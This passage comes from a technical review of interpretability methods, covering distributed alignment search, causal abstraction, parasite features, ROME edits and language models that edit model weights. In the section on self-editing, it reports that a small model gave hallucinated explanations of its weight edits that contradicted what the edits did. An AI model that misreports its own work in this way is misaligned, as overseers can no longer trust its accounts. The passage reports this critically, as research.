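These pathways were artificial, so the experiment shows that DAS can exploit a hidden pathway, but not that trained models contain many. Liu and Chen also looked for natural ones. They forced later neurons back into the range seen in normal runs with the same answer and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches depended heavily on out-of-range activity. The exception was a version of DAS that they barred from using the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement depended heavily on such activity, though they can't confirm that a hidden pathway was responsible. The check can also miss hidden pathways. It caught 80 to 94% of cases where a planted pathway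 pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of cases where each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the IOI table, both learned directions had a larger effect than the whole set of activations that contained them. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the change in the activations from base to source, and let w be the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes in each direction. For small changes, patching everything has an effect of w·Δ, and patching along a direction d has an effect of

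(w·d)(d·Δ).

If we split the activations into orthogonal directions, the effects of patching along each one add up to the effect of patching everything. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching everything only if the other directions have a negative combined effect.

Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching everything has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than patching everything because its patch also moves the second coordinate, which affects the output but never changes with the input. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching everything has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction, which is again a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction, has an effect of ½.

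The largest effect any single direction can have is ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|), where |w| and |Δ| are the lengths of w and Δ. In the three-unit network, the direction with this effect would raise the output from 1 to about 9.3, although the source input produces only 5.

Cross-entropy favors such directions because the loss keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable, even after the patch has matched the source run. Tanyel and Ayvaz demonstrate this in Qwen2.5-0.5B with a film review, from which the model has to conclude that the film is "great" or "terrible". They patched the last activations before the output. Overwriting all of them has the same effect as replacing the whole input, which they call the total effect. The direction DAS learned with cross-entropy had about three times the total effect.

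Across fourteen models and many tasks, DAS with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. The researchers then changed only the objective, replacing cross-entropy with the squared difference between the patch's effect and the total effect. From the same initial directions, DAS ended up a median of 3% away from the total effect, so most of the excess had come from the objective.

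Earlier in the network, a single site normally produces only part of the total effect, so Tanyel and Ayvaz use the effect of patching all the activations at that site as the reference. At the review's verb in layer 10, patching all the activations produced 0.09 times the total effect, while patching only the DAS direction produced 0.86 times. Most of the difference disappeared when they held the model's attention fixed, so the DAS patch had worked largely by making later heads attend to the verb. Directions optimized with a squared error that targeted the total effect still exceeded the reference at most such sites, but targeting the site's own reference removed most of the excess.

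IIA can hide this kind of excess because it measures only how often the model gives the right answer, not how strongly the model prefers it. If patching everything already gives the right answer on every pair, no direction can score higher. Comparing the sizes of the effects takes only a few extra runs per pair and no training.

Comparing a direction's effect with that of its whole component doesn't identify faithful directions. In GPT-2 small, patching the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful cut the logit gap by 140.7%, more than the 123.6% from patching the whole residual stream. The MLP direction differs in that patching its whole layer moves the output the wrong way. But that result shows only the layer's net effect, and it would be the same if the layer contained two real signals that cancel.

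## Matching a network to a high-level algorithm

A direction found by DAS usually represents one variable of an algorithm, such as the position of the repeated name in IOI. Causal abstraction covers the whole algorithm. A network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. The comparison requires an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The strength of the evidence from a match depends on which maps the researcher allows, because without any restriction almost every network matches every algorithm for the task the network performs.

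### Comparing two pairs of objects

The standard example is a task that David Premack introduced in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. For two squares and two stars the answer is yes, because both pairs match. For a square with a triangle and a circle with a star it is also yes, because neither pair matches. For two squares and a circle with a star it is no. As a formula, the answer is

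(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

Humans and chimpanzees can learn this hierarchical equality task, while pigeons so far have not. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that some psychologists expected neural networks to fail at it too, but small networks learn it well. There are at least three ways they might do it:

- Compare the left pair, compare the right pair, then compare the two results.
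- Compare the left pair and store the result, then work out the answer from that result and the right pair in a single step.
- Store a copy of the first object, then work out the answer from this copy and the other three objects in a single step.

All three algorithms give the same answer on every input, so only an intervention can distinguish them. Let the base input be square, square, star, star, and let the source input be square, triangle, star, star. In the second algorithm, the stored variable is "same" for the base and "different" for the source, so copying it from source to base changes the answer from yes to no. In the third algorithm, the stored variable is a square for both inputs, so copying it changes nothing.

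Geiger and colleagues define the general relation as follows. Let i be an intervention on the network N, let ω(i) be the matching intervention on the algorithm A, and let τ translate the state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm abstracts the network if

τ(N after i) = A after ω(i)

for every intervention in a chosen set. It makes no difference whether one intervenes on the network and then translates, or translates the intervention and then runs the algorithm.

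In practice, researchers check the outputs of interchange interventions:

1. Run the network on a base and a source input, and save one layer's activations from each run, h_b and h_s.
2. Apply the alignment map φ to both. This gives two new lists of numbers, of the same length as before, in which certain entries belong to each variable of the algorithm.
3. Copy the entries for one variable from the source list into the base list.
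4. Translate the result back into activations with φ⁻¹ and let the network finish its run.
5. Check whether the network's output agrees with the algorithm's output after the same swap.

Step 4 works only if φ is invertible. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains φ to make the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of new input pairs on which they agree.

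### From neurons to curved maps

Geiger and colleagues describe a hand-built network in which the algorithm's variables can be read directly from the units. Its first layer has four units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃). The first two are equal only when x₁ = x₂, so together they encode whether the left pair is the same. Networks that learn the task from examples rarely match the algorithm this directly. An earlier search of a trained network found no set of neurons that encoded this variable, but did find it after rotating the axes of the activation space.

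Alignment maps form a ladder, on which each kind includes the ones above it.

| Alignment map | What it can do | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Assign whole neurons to variables | Each variable has its own neurons |
| Rotation | Turn the axes first, then assign them | Variables lie along directions at right angles |
| Invertible linear map | Also stretch and skew the axes | Variables lie along directions at any angle |
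| Nonlinear invertible map | Also bend the space | Very little, if the map is flexible enough |

The step from rotations to general linear maps looks small, but it changes what a patch can do. With a rotation, a patch measures the difference between the inputs along one direction and writes it back along the same direction, as in DAS. With a general linear map, patching one entry gives

h_b + (r·(h_s − h_b)) w,

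where r and w can be different directions, provided that r·w = 1. The patch can then measure one thing and change another.

### When any algorithm fits

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that for any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions, some alignment map gives a perfect match, for every intervention that uses values the inputs can produce. The assumptions are:

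- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts and for digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- From every layer, the network can still reach every possible output, given suitable activations there.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
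- The network solves the task, so without interventions it already gives the same outputs as the algorithm.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a layer with two neurons. If we number the inputs, the map can translate the activations for input n into the pair (n, n), because every input has its own activations. Either entry then identifies the input. The first entry is assigned to the algorithm's variable, and we find the variable's value by looking up the input with that number and computing the value from it.

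Patching the variable from input 7 into a run on input 3 gives (7, 3), a pair that no input produces, so we can choose which activations it translates back into. We choose activations that make the network give the same answer the algorithm would give with its variable taken from input 7 and everything else from input 3. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. A small enough change to them leaves the answer the same, so there are infinitely many to choose from. Each mixed pair can therefore have its own activations, which keeps the map invertible. A longer argument extends the construction through all the layers.

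The map in this proof is effectively a huge lookup table. With it, the network matches all three algorithms for hierarchical equality, including two that store different information. A perfect match of this kind tells us nothing about the network beyond the proof's fifth assumption, that the network solves the task.

The other assumptions are mostly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though earlier tests suggest that real models can produce nearly any token. The theorem's weak point is that it establishes only that a map exists, not that training would find it or that a map trained on some inputs would work on others.

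### Matches in networks that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues therefore trained increasingly flexible maps. Their first network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and solved hierarchical equality more than 99% of the time. With rotations, the first two algorithms fitted much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but with a nonlinear map the fit was nearly perfect in all three layers. The apparent location of the variables thus depended on the choice of map. A researcher who used only rotations would naturally conclude that the network compares the pairs early on and that the results are hard to find by the third layer.

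The third algorithm, which stores the first object, stayed near 50% with every kind of map, about what guessing would give. The theorem implies that a perfect map should exist if its assumptions hold. The researchers checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations, so the network had apparently kept the identity of the first object. But it had pushed inputs with the same equality relations very close together. In the first layer, the smallest distance between two such inputs was about a twentieth of the smallest distance between inputs whose relations differed. A map has to magnify these differences to recover the object. A map trained on only 1,000 examples got over 99% of them right, but with 1.28 million examples, accuracy on the training examples didn't pass 55%. The map was probably too small to memorize so many answers.

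This failure shows that a nonlinear map of limited size is still restrictive. A low score may reflect the size of the map, the amount of training data or the network itself, and we can't tell which from the score.

The same method gave high scores on small networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% for the algorithm that compares both pairs, though this was the best of five runs and a typical run would score lower. The theorem doesn't apply to these networks because they don't solve the task, but training the map still found a good one.

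Results on language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues returned to IOI and tried to match Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights to the algorithm that stores the position of the repeated name and outputs the other name. They patched half of the dimensions in the middle layer.

Only the two larger models learned the task. With a nonlinear map, the IIA was perfect for randomly initialized models of all four sizes. Such a map could also match the trained versions of the two small models to the algorithm, though less completely than their random counterparts. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of its training. Rotations gave a good match only late in training, and their score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

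The maps for the random models had learned about particular names. The training and test data in these experiments shared names but no sentences. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, they could no longer match the random 410-million-weight model to the algorithm. The trained model still matched perfectly with the nonlinear map and fairly well with the rotation.

A search can also miss a match that exists. On the random 31-million-weight model, the map's error stayed flat for about 2,000 training steps before it suddenly dropped, so a researcher who stopped early would have reported no match. The researchers found no good map for one of five other training runs of the 410-million-weight model, although the model could do the task. They suspect they trained the map badly.

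Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, while one who allows any map will find the variables whether or not they are there. The older debate over how powerful a probe should be raised the same problem, and they note that it was never settled. They suggest using rotations when there is reason to think the variable is encoded linearly, and otherwise trading off a map's accuracy against its complexity. For IOI, the rotation's score is closely linked to the model's accuracy, which makes linear encoding look plausible, but they admit that they can't turn that intuition into an argument.

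### Parasite features

Linear maps don't remove the problem either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions into something that can be mistaken for a variable. The first, a discriminative direction, separates activations into two groups by some property of the input. The second, a steering direction, changes the output predictably when activations are pushed far enough along it. A parasite feature uses the first direction to push activations along the second, although the network doesn't normally connect them.

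The main example concerns grammar. An English model should assign a higher probability to "is" than to "are" after both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". An absurd algorithm would instead pick a singular verb for men and a plural verb for women. No competent model follows this algorithm. But models do encode gender, which they need to choose between "he" and "she", and they have a direction that affects the choice between "is" and "are".

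Two numbers are enough to see how a map can connect them. Let the first be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Let the second be −3 for both sentences, and let the model write "are" whenever it is above 0. A linear map can measure along r = (1, 0) and write along w = (1, 2). Patching from the woman's sentence into the man's then gives

(−1, −3) + 2 × (1, 2) = (1, 1),

and the model writes "are". Patching the other way gives (−1, −7), and it writes "is". So gender seems to control the verb. A rotation has to measure and write along the same direction, and in this example it can raise the second number by at most 1, from −3 to −2. The model would still write "is".

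The theorem in *Parasite Features* gives general conditions for this trick. A discriminative direction and a steering direction must exist and must not be parallel, and the two groups must be well separated:

gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2 δ_disc)

Here δ_disc is how far each group lies from the midpoint between them, and the spread is the greatest distance between two members of one group, both measured along the discriminative direction. The other quantities concern the steering direction. δ_steer is the threshold for changing the output, the gap is the smallest distance between any activations and that threshold, and max is the largest value that ordinary activations reach. If the condition holds, some invertible linear map moves activations across the threshold when the source comes from the other group and keeps them on the same side when the source comes from the same group. A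 similar theorem covers rotations, but the difference between the groups must already be large because a rotation can't magnify it.

The proof also assumes that the network's ordinary output agrees with the algorithm. This isn't true in the grammar example, since models write "The woman is". The researchers therefore trained patches between sentences of different gender to change the verb, and patches between sentences of the same gender to change nothing.

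This construction resembles the mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction that Makelov and colleagues described, which Sutter and colleagues regard as a special case of it. In a parasite, the first direction doesn't have to be disconnected, because the network may use it for some other purpose. The second doesn't have to be dormant, so the patched activations may look fairly ordinary. The reply that faithful directions often have a disconnected part therefore doesn't defend a parasite.

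### Gender, verbs and the carried one

To find parasites in real models, Sutter and colleagues used a map that rotates the activations and then applies a linear map to only two of the new coordinates, so it is barely more flexible than a rotation. In Pythia-1B, this was enough to make gender control whether the verb was singular or plural in sentences the map had not been trained on, and the effect was stronger than with a plain rotation.

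Rotations aren't always safer. The table gives the factor by which a patch shifted the odds between the two kinds of verb in two other models. The factors are calculated from the log-odds for the best layer.

| Model | Rotation | Rotation plus a small linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | about 8 | about 17 |
| GPT-2 medium | about 13 | about 12 |

Nobody would propose that gender determines the number of a verb, so this parasite is harmless. The second example is an algorithm that researchers have seriously considered. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes down 1 and carries 1 to the tens. A benchmark for interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that Llama-3.1-8B stores this carry. If it does, patching in the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81.

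Rotations had failed to find the carry variable. The slightly more flexible map found what looked like it, most clearly in layer 20, and a researcher could easily have reported that the carry was there all along and rotations were too restrictive to find it. Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to think that what the map found is a parasite.

The first is its geometry. They moved randomly chosen prompts to different points in the two-dimensional space they had found with the map and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the answer rose or fell by 10 along the other. By contrast, for the grammatical number of the subject in Pythia-1B, a variable they consider faithful, singular prompts already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts in the region that produces plural ones.

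They also trained maps for nine other algorithms, in which the carry changes the answer by a different whole number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. All nine fitted with at least 96.6% accuracy. The algorithms contradict one another, and at most one matches how people add. The algorithm is therefore non-identifiable, even with a nearly minimal set of maps. Méloux and colleagues had found rival algorithms by trying every candidate in a very small XOR network, but these rivals appeared in a language model with 8 billion weights.

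Finally, they removed the two-dimensional subspace. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random subspaces of the same size. The drop is somewhat larger than the random removals typically caused (their standard deviation was 0.13 points), but if the model relied on this subspace to carry, it should have gotten many sums wrong. The researchers caution that later layers can compensate for an ablation, and they don't conclude that the model has no carry, since it may encode one nonlinearly.

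The ten rival algorithms seem to deserve the most weight here, because self-repair can't explain them away. The geometric test is harder to judge because it relies on the two directions being "causally independent", a term Sutter and colleagues leave informal. They offer two signs, either of which is enough to show independence: the properties are unrelated in the training data, or movement along one direction doesn't affect the threshold along the other. Gender and verb number meet the first. A carry affects the tens digit, so in that case the argument has to rest on the second sign and on the other experiments.

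### Does a rock run a program?

Philosophers had a version of this dispute long before anyone applied it to trained networks. On an early account, a physical system runs a program if some mapping from its states to the program's states makes the two go through the same steps. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this condition is far too easy to satisfy. For example, if a rock warming in the sun passes through four states, we can label the first and third "A" and the other two "B". On this account, the rock then runs a program that alternates between A and B.

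David Chalmers answered that the program's state should have several parts, and that the system must divide into matching parts with the same causal relations among them. This rules out the labelled rock, because the labels don't specify what would happen if one part changed while the others stayed the same. Geiger and colleagues offer causal abstraction as an exact version of this kind of answer. But the 2025 triviality theorem already allows for interventions on separate variables, and every algorithm still fits, so causal conditions alone don't rule out an alignment map that contains all the answers.

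Geiger and colleagues define what it means for a system to implement an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted translations. They illustrate why the class matters with a circuit for hierarchical equality. One part of the circuit compares the left pair, and another takes all four objects and computes the final answer directly. No part compares the right pair, but the first result and the final answer together determine whether the right pair matches. Under a permissive translation, the circuit can therefore count as comparing both pairs. But to set the left comparison to "different" in the translated version, we have to fix one part of the circuit and also replace the rule that the other part follows. Whether the circuit compares both pairs depends on whether we count those changes as a single intervention.

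Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on which maps are allowed, but that choice need not be arbitrary. One reason to prefer linear maps is that later layers can easily read linearly encoded information. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which researchers had found a nonlinear encoding of such a variable, although small recurrent networks do have them. Simple maps can also help distinguish between rival algorithms. Sutter and colleagues trained a network on a task that can be written as "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" or as "Q and (P or R)". When the maps were rotations, the second version fitted better, and the first version's score fell towards 50% in later layers.

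Even with a fixed class of maps, the best-fitting algorithm may not be the best explanation. Suppose a network follows the two-comparison algorithm except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception fits perfectly, so strictly speaking the network implements that one. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, because it lets us describe the exception as an error and may predict better in general. They think we should look to generalization and prediction to resolve these disputes.

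The experiment with new names supports them, since it distinguished a trained Pythia model from a random one. But testing on new words isn't enough to expose a parasite. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on reviews such as "The movie was excellent and pleasant" to make the topic control the verdict, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. They then tested it with nouns and adjectives that weren't in its training data. For example, patching the topic from a sentence that praises a breakfast into one that praises a concert with the same adjectives should push the model towards "negative". Patches of this kind made the intended verdict about 37 times as likely relative to the other one.

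Another part of Geiger and colleagues' account handles this case better. They say that something inside a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and it can misrepresent the property. The topic direction does carry information about the topic. But in an ordinary run the model should judge a review by its adjectives, so the direction probably fails the second requirement. IIA can't detect this failure because it measures the output after a patch, and the patch itself may have created the connection between the direction and the output.

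## Edits to a model's weights as explanations

Patching overwrites activations during a single run, but researchers can also change a model's weights. For example, they can edit one layer until the model answers that the Space Needle is in Paris. Edits to many different layers produce this answer, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model had stored the Space Needle's location in the edited layer.

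### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the activations behind a fact and then edited the weights that produce them. For the first step they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its activations. The answer is "Seattle".
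2. Add random noise to the numbers that encode "Space Needle" and run the model again. "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject ("Needle") brought back 8.7 points in layer 15. At that token, the MLP layers contributed much more than the attention heads, with peaks of 6.6 and 1.6 points. (Zhang and Nanda later found that noise exaggerates such peaks.)

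Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that a middle MLP layer works like a lookup table. The layer's neuron activations k are the key, and its second weight matrix W turns them into a value, v = Wk. Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes the value for one key:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here k\* is the average key for the Space Needle across several contexts. A gradient search finds v\*, an output that makes the model answer "Paris" while barely changing its other predictions about the Space Needle. The vector Λ is the difference between the wanted and current outputs, scaled so that the edited layer returns exactly v\* for k\*. The matrix C summarizes how active the neurons are on Wikipedia text, and its inverse shifts the change towards neurons that are less active on other text.

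Suppose a layer has two input neurons and one output, with weights of 2 and 1. The subject activates both neurons at 1, so the output is 3, and we want 5. If C is the identity matrix, ROME raises both weights by 1. If C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, because other text activates the first neuron more, ROME raises the first weight by only 0.4 and the second by 1.6, which also gives an output of 5.

In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in nearly all of 7,500 test cases, and in 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects, the right answer was still more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edits. Edits generalized best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, roughly where causal tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores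 facts. But they also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence that a fact is stored in one particular layer.

### Tracing doesn't predict the best layer to edit

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, instead compared the two methods fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and applied ROME to each of those layers separately. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

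rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, and edits work best there, then facts with a stronger tracing effect at a layer should be easier to edit at that layer. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Tracing also located many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target, yet edits within that range could change those facts.

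In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. But the average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the rest. That would have left little for tracing to explain.

That can't be the whole reason, because tracing also helped little when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to produce the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is the situation in causal tracing itself. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing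 the layer by tracing.

Causal tracing measures where activations carry information about the answer, while editing measures where changing the weights can alter the answer. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information from other layers, but they don't conclude that causal tracing is useless.

A successful edit may not show where a behavior is located in a network, even if the edit is very small. An edit to half the network could probably produce any behavior, but small edits can also succeed in places that don't seem related to the behavior. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tested edits meant to make a model more truthful, picking 24 attention heads at random and searching for the best edit to each one separately. Five of these single-head edits worked as well as editing 16 heads, although probes for truthfulness did poorly on all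 five heads.

### An edit can create a pathway

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation of why ROME works in layers that may not hold the fact. They illustrate the basic idea with a three-unit network in which h₁ carries the input but has an output weight of zero, and the output comes from h₃. If we raise h₁'s output weight from 0 to 4, the output for an input of 1 changes from 1 to 5. The edit works by connecting information that the network carried but didn't use.

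For real models, they showed that a rank-one edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction in the activations. Write the edit as Ŵ = W + abᵀ. For activations x, it adds (b·x)a to the layer's output. Removing a direction v from the activations, so that x becomes x − (v·x)v, instead adds

−(v·x)Wv.

The two changes match if Wv points along a and v·x closely tracks −b·x, up to a constant. (Unlike in ordinary patching, v can have any length.) Makelov and colleagues found that the best choice has the form

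v = αW⁺a + u,

where W⁺a is a pattern of activations that W turns into a, α is a constant, and u is disconnected, meaning that W ignores it. The first part determines what the intervention adds to the output, and u adjusts how much it adds on each input.

In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, this intervention closely matched ROME's edits. When the researchers removed u, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. The intervention therefore relied on activations that had no effect on the original weights' output, much as the DAS directions in MLP layers did. Conversely, any patch along one direction between two facts has a rank-one edit with the same effect on the layer's output at that token, and the patch and the edit led to very similar predictions. Directions that work this way probably exist in many MLP layers, so successful edits should too.

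### What a successful edit is evidence for

An edit is supposed to change the model, so opening a new pathway is not a flaw. Makelov and colleagues accept this and use "illusion" only for the inference that the edited layer had stored the fact. Someone can use ROME to correct an outdated answer without knowing where the old answer came from.

Someone who only wants to change a model's answers needs only control, meaning that the edit changes the intended answers and no others. ROME's results on paraphrases and similar subjects are good evidence of control, within limits. Editing "The Space Needle is in Seattle" doesn't change the reverse statement, that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle. Makelov and colleagues also cite studies in which edits often failed to update facts that follow logically from the edited one.

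A part of a network is sufficient for an answer if it can produce that answer while the rest of the network stays as it is. Causal tracing supports partial sufficiency for the activations at the subject's last token, since restoring them recovers some of the lost probability. ROME supports sufficiency for the weights of a single layer, but only for the new answer that the edit inserts.

The claim that these weights store a fact means that the unedited model gets its answer from them. A successful edit doesn't establish this. Hase and colleagues found that edits worked at nearly every layer they tried, so the same reasoning would support the same claim about nearly all of those layers.

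### Language models that edit weights

Since November 2026, language models have been writing such edits themselves. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without gradients or training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of test problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The researchers say Astra found and fixed a fault in the weights that sent the model into reasoning loops.

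The gain is large, and other groups have found gains on held-out problems too. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, ran 16 searches with Astra as the editor, on two models and seven benchmarks. The best edits to Qwen3.5-0.8B added 29.45 percentage points on MATH-500 and 36.72 on an instruction-following test. But in six searches Astra kept the original weights because it could not confirm an improvement. One candidate edit to a larger model gained 29.69 points on the development problems but lost 0.35 on held-out ones.

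In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had models edit themselves. The best edit by a model with 27 billion weights raised its accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 new problems. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made one that broke them.

These results are good evidence of control. They are weaker evidence that particular weights were at fault, because very different edits also help Qwen3.5-0.8B. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, an online demonstration, shows Astra's original edit in layers 15 and 19. The three searches by Hu, Tang and colleagues on the same task all changed the last layer, 23, but in different ways. In *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the small model edited itself, and one of its successful edits changed just 16 numbers in layer 0.

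| Editor | Layers changed | Weights changed | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra (Takehi and colleagues) | 15 and 19 | 131,072 | 40.2 |
| Astra (Hu, Tang and colleagues), first search | 23 | 1,023 | 29.45 |
| Astra, second search | 23 | 1,037,572 | 5.00 |
| Astra, third search | 23 | 1,981,083 | 27.30 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B itself (Ling and colleagues) | 0 | 16 | 17.2 |

The likely reason is that the model has one dominant failure, looping. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports that 93% of the model's answers on MATH-500 reached the 32,768-token limit without finishing. Any edit that stops the looping can therefore raise accuracy sharply, whatever the cause of the looping. Astra could not meaningfully improve the mathematics of another small model, Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops.

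Other methods can find edits that stop the loops. Barry used a linear program, a standard optimization method. The resulting edit took a few minutes to find and changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) used gradient descent. With answers limited to 8,000 tokens, its edit reached 48.0% on MATH-500, compared with 24.0% for Astra's and 15.6% for the unedited model. *A Bias in Disguise* describes these two edits as different kinds of change, so the success of either one doesn't establish that edit's account of the fault.

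Fan and colleagues ran a test with a fault whose location they knew. They overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model with large random values, and told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. The undamaged model found the damaged matrix and wrote new values, which restored the copy to 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks not used during the repair. This is much better evidence that a model can locate a fault, but the random values were 200 times the usual size, and faults that arise in training are probably much harder to find.

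### Edits that follow the order of a list

Ling and colleagues studied how Qwen3.5-0.8B chooses its edits. The model receives a catalog of 318 weight tensors (blocks of weights), picks one or two, reads some of their values and summary statistics, and proposes a change with an explanation. A separate program tests each change on practice problems and keeps it if the model gets enough additional answers right.

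The best results from many runs of this process raised accuracy from 11.8% to 62.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 7.0% to 32.2% on MATH-500. In runs that the researchers had picked in advance, with the catalog in layer order, the average gains were 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 points on MATH-500.

When the catalog listed the layers in order, 62% of valid edits fell in layer 0, compared with 2.9% when the order was random. Layer 0 held 4.4% of the entries. The preference for layer 0 was already there in the first proposal of each round, before the model had received any test results from that round. The model seems to have started at the top of the list, but a reader who saw only the successful edits might conclude that it had traced its loops to layer 0.

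The two versions differed in more than the order of the catalog. In the ordered version, the model also chose a layer before choosing a tensor, and the tests used more practice problems. Reversing the catalog would show whether the preference moves to the last layer, but Ling and colleagues have not yet done this.

The model often hallucinated its explanations. One explanation was that some weights had been multiplied by −1.9795 by mistake and that the edit would undo this. Undoing it would require division, but the edit multiplied the weights by nearly the same number again. That edit and a second change in the same proposal produced a model with 61.0% accuracy on GSM8K. Another explanation was only the sentence "The cost of one chair is $11", from an answer to a practice problem. Anyone judging these explanations by the gains in accuracy would have accepted some that contradict the edits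 they describe.

Ling and colleagues also replaced the model with a program that proposed random edits, using the randomly ordered catalog. On GSM8K, the best result from random search was 32.8%, about the same as the model's 31.9%. On MATH-500, random search found no improvement with the same number of attempts, while the model reached 17.3%. The model's proposals were therefore sometimes better than random edits, even though its explanations were unreliable.

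This doesn't show that Astra's explanations are wrong, since Astra is far more capable and could analyze the weights with code. Its main edit was also of a kind the random program could not produce. But Astra had also published a simpler edit, which set 256 columns of one matrix to zero and did about as well as the best of 352 random edits on each benchmark. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns more generally that an edit may improve a benchmark because of search rather than any understanding of the weights.

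Some edits that language models make to another model's weights can be explained and checked. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave frontier models 16 examples of a simple task, such as finding antonyms, and had them edit Qwen2.5-0.5B to do the task without examples in its prompt. The frontier models often measured how examples in a prompt shift the residual stream, then wrote that shift into a few MLP units that had been almost inactive. The researchers could read this mechanism from the changed weights. When they applied only the readable part of each sparse edit, accuracy was preserved in 37 of 47 runs, though in 28 of those the readable part was the whole edit.

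This is good evidence about how the edits work, but it doesn't show that the original model used those units for the task, because the editors had built the mechanism. The new units also respond to the format of the prompt. When Skianis and Likas reworded the prompts as questions and answers, the accuracy of one editor's models fell from 88.5% to 13%, while the unedited model with examples in its prompt still got 89% right.

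## Explanations in words and the candidates investigators think of

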